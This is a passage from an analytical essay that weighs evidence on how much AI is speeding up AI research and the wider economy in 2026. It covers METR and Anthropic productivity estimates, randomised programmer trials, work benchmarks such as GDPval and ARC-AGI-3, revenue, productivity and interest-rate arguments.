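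The second step concerns experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. Suppose the two matter equally and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. The pace of software progress then varies with the square root of researchers' speed, so tripling the pace requires researchers to work nine times as fast.

The same arithmetic can be run for smaller changes:

| Researchers' speed | Pace of software progress | Overall pace of progress |
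|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of roughly 4 to 9 for a doubling. The required uplift rises as the fast progress continues, because the company uses up easy ideas sooner and can't hire people any faster than before. Cotra's guess for October 2026 is about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. An uplift of 10 would mean that researchers do everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking to one another, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

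The required uplift is very sensitive to METR's estimate of the acceleration. If the true acceleration is 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, AI would need to make researchers only about 2.6 times as fast, even if it caused all of the acceleration. Someone who finds a tenfold uplift absurd could therefore accept an estimate near the bottom of METR's range.

### What the companies report about their own work

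Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much research those extra lines of code represent. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal view, which some colleagues reject. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then in a standard economic model their total output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would therefore mean about 2.8 times as much research.

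Suppose that thinking and discussion were a strict bottleneck, with every piece of code needing a fixed amount of them. A researcher who had spent half the day coding and could now code instantly would have twice as much time for the other work, and so could produce at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so either their other work is not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code is of little use.

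Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. People at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, and AI can also use more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable work, though the estimate was very imprecise. Adjusting for that lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and help with other work would raise it.

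Code is the part of research that AI does best, so Anthropic's other tests are more informative about what might come next. In one, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

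Both tests have a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic also looked at research taste, the ability that matters most in the AI Futures Model once AI does all the coding. It found 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the AI's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when its staff had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Claude has better taste than they do. The improvement over five months is more meaningful, although the judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

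In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, rather than just assisting with it (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced this measure, also proposed tracking how companies divide up their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the computing power for research in one week of July. If the two figures use similar definitions, the projects Claude leads tend to need less computing power than the ones people lead, which would fit with Anthropic still having people lead its most expensive experiments.

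Staff have reported much larger effects when asked directly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic believed the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold uplift would be as valuable as giving every employee four working hours for each real one, and that Claude was very unlikely to be providing that. By October, the multiple reported in informal polls, which staff answered with emoji on the company's chat system, had reached 12.

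There are good reasons to discount such answers. In May, METR (2026) explained that it had already reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found it weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. In METR's own survey that month, people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). METR's staff, who knew about past gaps between perceived and actual productivity, gave lower answers than any other group.

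### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Tadepalli thinks that the uplift needed to support METR's findings is implausibly high. The argument turns on what a company would give up to keep its AI. It uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers seven times as fast, which is well below the 12 in the polls. Taking AI away would then divide labour by 7 and multiply the pace of progress by 7^(−0.55), or 0.34. Cutting computing power for experiments to a fraction *c* of its current level would slow progress by the same amount if *c*^0.45 = 0.34, which makes *c* about 0.09. The company should therefore be willing to lose 91% of that computing power before giving up its AI. Tadepalli calculates that it should also be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, and suspects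 that few people at Anthropic would agree to either. For an uplift of 12, the company should be willing to lose 95% of its computing power for experiments.

OpenAI has put a similar question to its own researchers. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation in reverse, a 30% loss of computing power multiplies the pace by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85, so researchers would have to be about 1.3 times as fast to make up for it. In Greenblatt's model, that speedup would increase the pace of overall progress by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

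This figure understates the total uplift from AI because it leaves out the uplift GPT-5.2 already provided. OpenAI's researchers were estimating the improvement over that model, while Anthropic's staff were comparing AI with no AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made people 1.6 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2.1. The 1.6 is what Kwa's square-root rule gives for Anthropic's code output in late 2025, so it is only a rough guide to OpenAI. A total uplift of 2.1 would still be much too small to double the pace of progress.

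| Evidence | Uplift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers' trade-offs | 1.3 | Compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2 |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | People judged their own work |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | About 2.5 | Lines of code may be a poor measure of research |
| Anthropic's poll of research staff, March 2026 | 4 | People judged their own work |
| Anthropic's informal polls, October 2026 | 12 | Emoji votes, with little control over who answered or how |
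| Cotra, uplift needed to double the pace | About 10 | Assumes computing power for experiments grew as usual |

Cotra finds it striking that the last two rows are so close. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the polls were better. Tadepalli points out that people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, and that people easily generalise from a single burst of fast work. For example, Tadepalli's review of METR's report took eight hours with AI and might have taken a week without it, a fivefold gain that probably applies to few other jobs.

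The trade-off questions have weaknesses too. Almost nobody has lost most of their colleagues, so answers to such a question may reflect loyalty more than productivity. Greenblatt's formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. A company that dismissed 98% of them would lose knowledge that no amount of speed could replace, so someone could refuse the deal even if the uplift were high. The question about computing power avoids most of these problems, and 91% is still hard to believe.

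METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and based its case for a large effect of AI mainly on material that Tadepalli and Cotra have not seen. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

#### Computing power for experiments

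Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration, which METR did not rule out, is that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), published on 28 November, estimates the size of this effect by assuming that researchers who could test twice as many ideas got about twice as many chips.

If Anthropic did this, the exponents in Greenblatt's model assign 55% of the credit to labour and 45% to computing power. Dividing the 80% that METR attributes to AI in that ratio gives 44 percentage points to AI's direct help and 36 to the extra chips, which is why Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

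Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If the chips were worth adding only because AI had made researchers so productive, AI can reasonably be credited with the whole effect. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company can copy software for almost nothing but has to buy chips or take them from its customers. If extra chips account for nearly half of the acceleration, progress can keep accelerating only if the supply of chips does too. The scarcity of chips also weakens Tadepalli's argument, since Anthropic may have wanted to expand its experiments in proportion and been unable to.

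Even by Tadepalli's division, AI's direct contribution is considerable. If progress doubled in speed and AI accounts for 44% of that, AI directly sped it up by a factor of 2^0.44, or about 1.36, which is above the range Greenblatt had expected.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its computing power for experiments has grown since 2024. The figures for one week in July show how the company divided its chips then, but not whether researchers had many more chips than a year earlier.

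#### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence comes from competition between the companies. In spring 2026 Google DeepMind's best public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Many observers, including Tadepalli, thought better internal models would keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. By November DeepMind's Gemini 4 models were doing very well on benchmarks. But Tadepalli thinks the research automation results in DeepMind's Gemini 4 safety report look more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. OpenAI's results are mixed, and its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them.

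DeepMind's recovery suggests that talent, chips and good decisions still matter at least as much as help from AI. However, comparing public models can mislead, because each company chooses when to release its models. Anthropic may have widened its lead internally while the public gap closed, and Tadepalli accepts that an internal gap probably remains. A company that was behind may also have had easier gains to make, because it could aim for results its rivals had already shown to be possible.

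The next year should make this argument easier to judge. If Anthropic is making two years' progress a year mainly because of its own AI, DeepMind will find it hard to keep up without similar help. If DeepMind keeps up while reporting much less automation, METR's estimate of AI's contribution will look too high.

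## Experiments on AI at work and data from the economy

The dispute over Anthropic's uplift is partly about whether people can tell how much AI helps them. Researchers outside the AI companies have tested this by randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others, and by counting what people produce with it. Economic data can then show whether anyone is paying for this output and whether it makes the economy grow faster.

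### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR ran the best-known randomised trial between February and June 2025, with tools that are now several generations old (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who helped maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, and who had worked on their project for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 jobs. Because the programmers had defined the jobs beforehand, producing longer code or splitting one job into several could not by itself make AI look useful.

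The jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. A job that takes two hours without AI would have taken 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 1 hour 36. Economists and machine-learning specialists who forecast the result were further off, expecting AI to cut the time by almost 40%.

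The slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it even then. The participants knew their code unusually well, the projects had very high standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main tool, Cursor, before. The programmers' overestimate of their speed with AI, by a factor of about 1.5, is more relevant here. If Anthropic's research staff made the same error in March 2026, the fourfold gain they reported was really about 2.7-fold, but nobody has measured whether the bias is as large with newer tools.

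METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 gives some reason to think people still overestimate how much AI helps them. The median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was finding that AI slowed a different group of programmers. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

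METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten programmers from the first trial, 47 new ones and newer AI tools. This time, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per job by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

The true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers liked using AI too much to take part. Some refused to do half their work without it, even for pay, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred others.

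Suppose, for example, that a programmer has eight two-hour jobs on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one job that AI cuts from twenty hours to two. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the programmer leaves the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR thinks this bias affected only a minority of people and jobs, but it cannot measure the jobs that programmers left out.

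Measuring how long a job took also became harder, because programmers would start an AI agent on one job and work on another while they waited. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could instead assign AI by person rather than by job, which would stop participants from holding back particular jobs but would make AI enthusiasts even less willing to join. Under any of these designs, participants lose more time as AI improves, because some of the work must still be done without it.

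### From more code to finished software

Records of ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what AI caused. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

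To estimate how much of the doubling in output came from AI, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for everyone at once. Better AI models or other changes at the company could explain it, so AI multiplied output by somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.1 in total.

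Even the lower figure is uncertain, because people who are already productive may use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues reply that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable place to look for gains, since it set no limits on what programmers could spend on AI.

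Programmers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise either. But the company was checking its code less carefully. The load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The revert rate reflects obvious failures found within days or weeks, so it would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain in three years.

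The gains were also concentrated in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with an estimated 12% in older ones, which could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers working on large, mature projects.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code becomes software that people use. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each adopter of AI with a similar programmer in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

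| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards the customer, from 180% in commits to 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025. But they found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or the number of ratings. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

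Their explanation is that writing code is one step in a chain, and that people still do much of the rest, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single step in which the two count equally, this gives

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

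If human effort stays at 1 and code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so further gains depend almost entirely on more or better human effort.

This resembles Ege Erdil's argument about bottlenecks, but it is weak evidence about the future because AI can also take over the later steps. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% by the end. The elasticity describes how people worked with the tools of 2022 to 2026. A system that met the usual definitions of AGI would not need a person to review its code.

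Usage may also have stayed flat because people have limited time for apps and need time to discover new ones. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether usage was flat for these reasons or because the new apps were worse. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, including the code behind AI research.

### Tests on whole paid jobs

Several tests measure whether AI can do a complete piece of paid work. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, and puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The median project is much smaller than the average, at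 about 11.5 hours and $200, according to Scale AI. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the test came out in autumn 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. Some of the rise came from a better set-up, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. The new score therefore better reflects what a customer could get from AI, but the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best possible score is probably higher now.

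For now, the graders have to be human. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader who did not open the 3D model would have missed this.

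The same data make it harder to justify extending METR's time horizons to all office work. AI did not do worse on projects that took people longer. It failed at some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished others in minutes that would take a person hours. Task length is a good guide to difficulty in software, but apparently a poor one across freelance work as a whole.

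AI did much better on OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025. OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

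At about the same time, AI matched professionals on nearly half the tasks in one test and on one in 40 projects in the other. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval consists mostly of producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at, while many of the freelance projects require skilled use of design or video software. Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not show that AI could replace a profession.

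Epoch AI tried to test something closer to a whole job by giving six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That is a big improvement on February, when an Epoch researcher tried to hand his work over to AI and it failed every task. But a draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may take an employee as long to fix as to write from scratch, and even the newer models in Hong's later test did not reach the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

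AI may still be improving across many kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found gradual gains across most kinds of task and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that pattern holds, offices will have some warning before AI can do most of their work. However, the study left out tasks that a language model cannot attempt at all, and those may be the last to be automated.

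### Revenue, investment and productivity

Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers have to pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026.

Two companies growing at steady rates can produce this apparent acceleration. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The total's growth rate can keep rising only until the faster company earns nearly all the revenue, and much of that company's growth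 may have come from taking its rival's customers.

Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips. A chip that rents for about $2 an hour can run roughly ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If each of them could replace someone who earns $50 an hour, companies would bid the rent much higher. Rents used to fall by around 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months. The rise is consistent with AI labour becoming more valuable, though slow construction of data centres could also explain it. A price of a few dollars an hour is still far below what a full replacement for an office worker would be worth.

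Investors are betting on large profits from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025. Investors don't need to expect AGI to make that bet, since selling AI tools to a large share of the world's offices would be a very big business.

The gains are much harder to find in national productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI. Their executives thought it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Orrell also reports an analysis of the 500 large companies in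 the S&P 500 by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven biggest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493.

This is all consistent with the field studies. Suppose that software development is 3% of the economy and that AI makes it 30% more productive over two years, in line with the rise in releases. That would add 0.9% to total output, or less than half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move productivity. GDP also omits some benefits, such as the value US consumers get from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, which Stanford HAI estimates at $172 billion a year.

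Economists also expect modest effects from AI that is much better than today's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. Yet the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI does almost any five-day freelance programming job.

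The economists also forecast what would happen if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, a scenario much like LEAP's. They expected growth of 3.5% in 2050 and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the US economy grew that fast in the decades after the Second World War.

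Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. An economist's low growth forecast is therefore poor evidence that they expect such AI to take a long time. The literature they review is just as divided. Daron Acemoglu calculates that realistic near-term adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The two estimates are compatible, because Acemoglu's is about limited automation over the next few years and the other is about machines that can do nearly everyone's job.

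### What interest rates could reveal

Bond markets are evidence of what people with money at stake expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AGI soon. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and companies that expect AI to be hugely profitable want to borrow to build more of it. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction should raise rates too.

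In its simplest form, the relation is

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth in consumption

where ρ (rho) is how much people prefer having money now to having it later, and γ (gamma) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Suppose that consumption would normally grow by 2% a year, and that AI might raise this to a higher rate from the sixth year onwards. The rate on a ten-year bond should then rise as follows:

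| Growth from the sixth year | If investors are certain of it | If they give it a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 9 percentage points | 1.3 points |
| 5% a year | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 2% for most of 2025, about half of what it had been in 2000. Investors were therefore far from certain that explosive growth would come within a few years. Yields are less informative about milder expectations. A 20% chance of 5% growth would add only 0.3 percentage points to the yield, which a change in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily hide. Yields from 2025 also can't show how investors reacted to the news of autumn 2026.

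The argument's logic is open to objection, as well as its precision. Investors may not have thought much about AGI, in which case the rate reflects their inattention. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that anyone who knows better could profit by betting on higher rates, and could do so before AGI arrives, as soon as other investors changed their minds. But that could take years, a few believers cannot move a market as large as the one for US government debt, and nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die.

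A more basic objection is that the incomes of people who buy bonds may not grow in line with the average. If AI makes the owners of a few companies very rich and puts many other people out of work, workers who see this coming should save more, which pushes interest rates down. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study thought that if AI progressed rapidly, the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth by 2050. If the gains are that uneven, workers' fear of losing their jobs could cancel much of the rise in rates expected from faster growth.

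Interest rates also respond to growth, and only indirectly to AGI. If those economists are right that even rapid progress brings growth of 3.5%, investors would have little reason to demand higher rates even if AGI were two years away. Low rates are strong evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon, but weak evidence about what AI companies will be able to build.

### Slow effects and early AGI

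Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give the most recent version of the argument that AI's effects will come slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on those abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones.

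Their argument has some historical support. He and his colleagues note that companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also reorganised their work and trained their staff. The company in their study had eager managers and unlimited budgets, but still needed ten months to double its pull requests and had to rebuild its review process during that time, so a hospital or a tax office would presumably take longer.

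However, Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. AI that could do a whole job might also require firms to reorganise less than a tool does, because they could treat it much like a new employee. And new firms built around AI could take customers from older ones that are slow to change.

Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about AI's effects, AGI could still arrive soon, because neither LEAP's definition nor the AI Futures Project's milestones require wide use. Someone could accept that adoption will be slow and still expect AGI in 2028, followed by twenty years in which hospitals, courts and schools work out how to use it. Slow adoption would most delay milestones such as rapid economic growth or, at least on RAND's reading, the full automation of labour.

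Slow adoption also matters least in AI research. An AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training, and its staff know the tools better than anyone and don't need a regulator's permission to use them for research. If an intelligence explosion is possible, it could be well under way before most other employers have adopted the new models.

Adoption affects timelines through money. AI companies pay for their chips with revenue and with funding from investors who expect revenue to grow. If most customers see as little return as the 493 companies in Slok's comparison, they may cut their spending, and investors may then stop funding larger training runs. Computing power would grow more slowly, and on most models AI's abilities would too. As of early 2026, revenue was still growing fast enough to make such a slowdown look unlikely in the near term.

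The "growing chasm" is a different kind of objection because it is about what AI can do. If AI keeps improving at work that a program can check but stalls on everything else, AGI will come late even if organisations adopt AI quickly.

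## Whether current systems approach human general ability

The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe appears clearly in the test results of 2026. AI did extraordinarily well on games, proofs and forecasts, where answers can eventually be checked, but little better than guessing on a test of research judgement, where the only standard is the opinion of experienced people. Anyone who expects AGI soon has to assume that AI's judgement will improve as its mathematics has, and fairly quickly. Much of the theoretical debate about current methods is over whether this is possible.

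### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games with no stated rules or aim. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit built around tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore the game, work out how it behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games rely only on basic notions such as objects and movement, so factual knowledge helps little.

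The score depends on whether a player finishes a level and how many actions it takes. A system that finishes after hundreds of wasted actions gets little credit, so a score below 1% does not mean that it failed 99% of the levels. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This baseline is stricter than an average person's performance because it leaves out people who never finished the level.

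The best score when the test came out was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The 100% was the first perfect score. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

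| Month in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The standard setup deletes a system's reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup keeps the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a common setup makes the comparison between companies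 fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still thinks that a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

The adapted setup seems the better comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. The standard setup partly tests how well a model can write notes to use once its earlier reasoning is gone. GPT-6 Astra could evidently work out the games but had much more trouble leaving itself good notes. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it, while its adapted score never fell below 96.7%.

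With the adapted setup and the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but reported that this had turned out to be wrong. People remain far cheaper. The standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, enough to pay for about 2,000 attempts by human players at ARC Prize's rate.

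The games also show how much today's models can learn while in use. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a freely available Chinese model that plays them offline on a single graphics processor. It tries a few moves, writes down which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, saves useful scripts, and rereads these files when its working context runs out. Nobody trained the model on the test games, yet its best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Notes can therefore substitute for a good deal of learning, at least during a nine-hour session, though they would have to do far more to replace what an employee learns over three years.

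ARC Prize does not regard any of this as proof of AGI. The games are small, they behave the same way every time, and each has a definite goal. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warned that even carefully made puzzle sets can lose their value when training data targets them. It is unclear how much of the rise from 0.5% came from such training, although a model that had only memorised other games would still have to work out the rules of new ones.

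### Proofs, forecasts and a simulated robot

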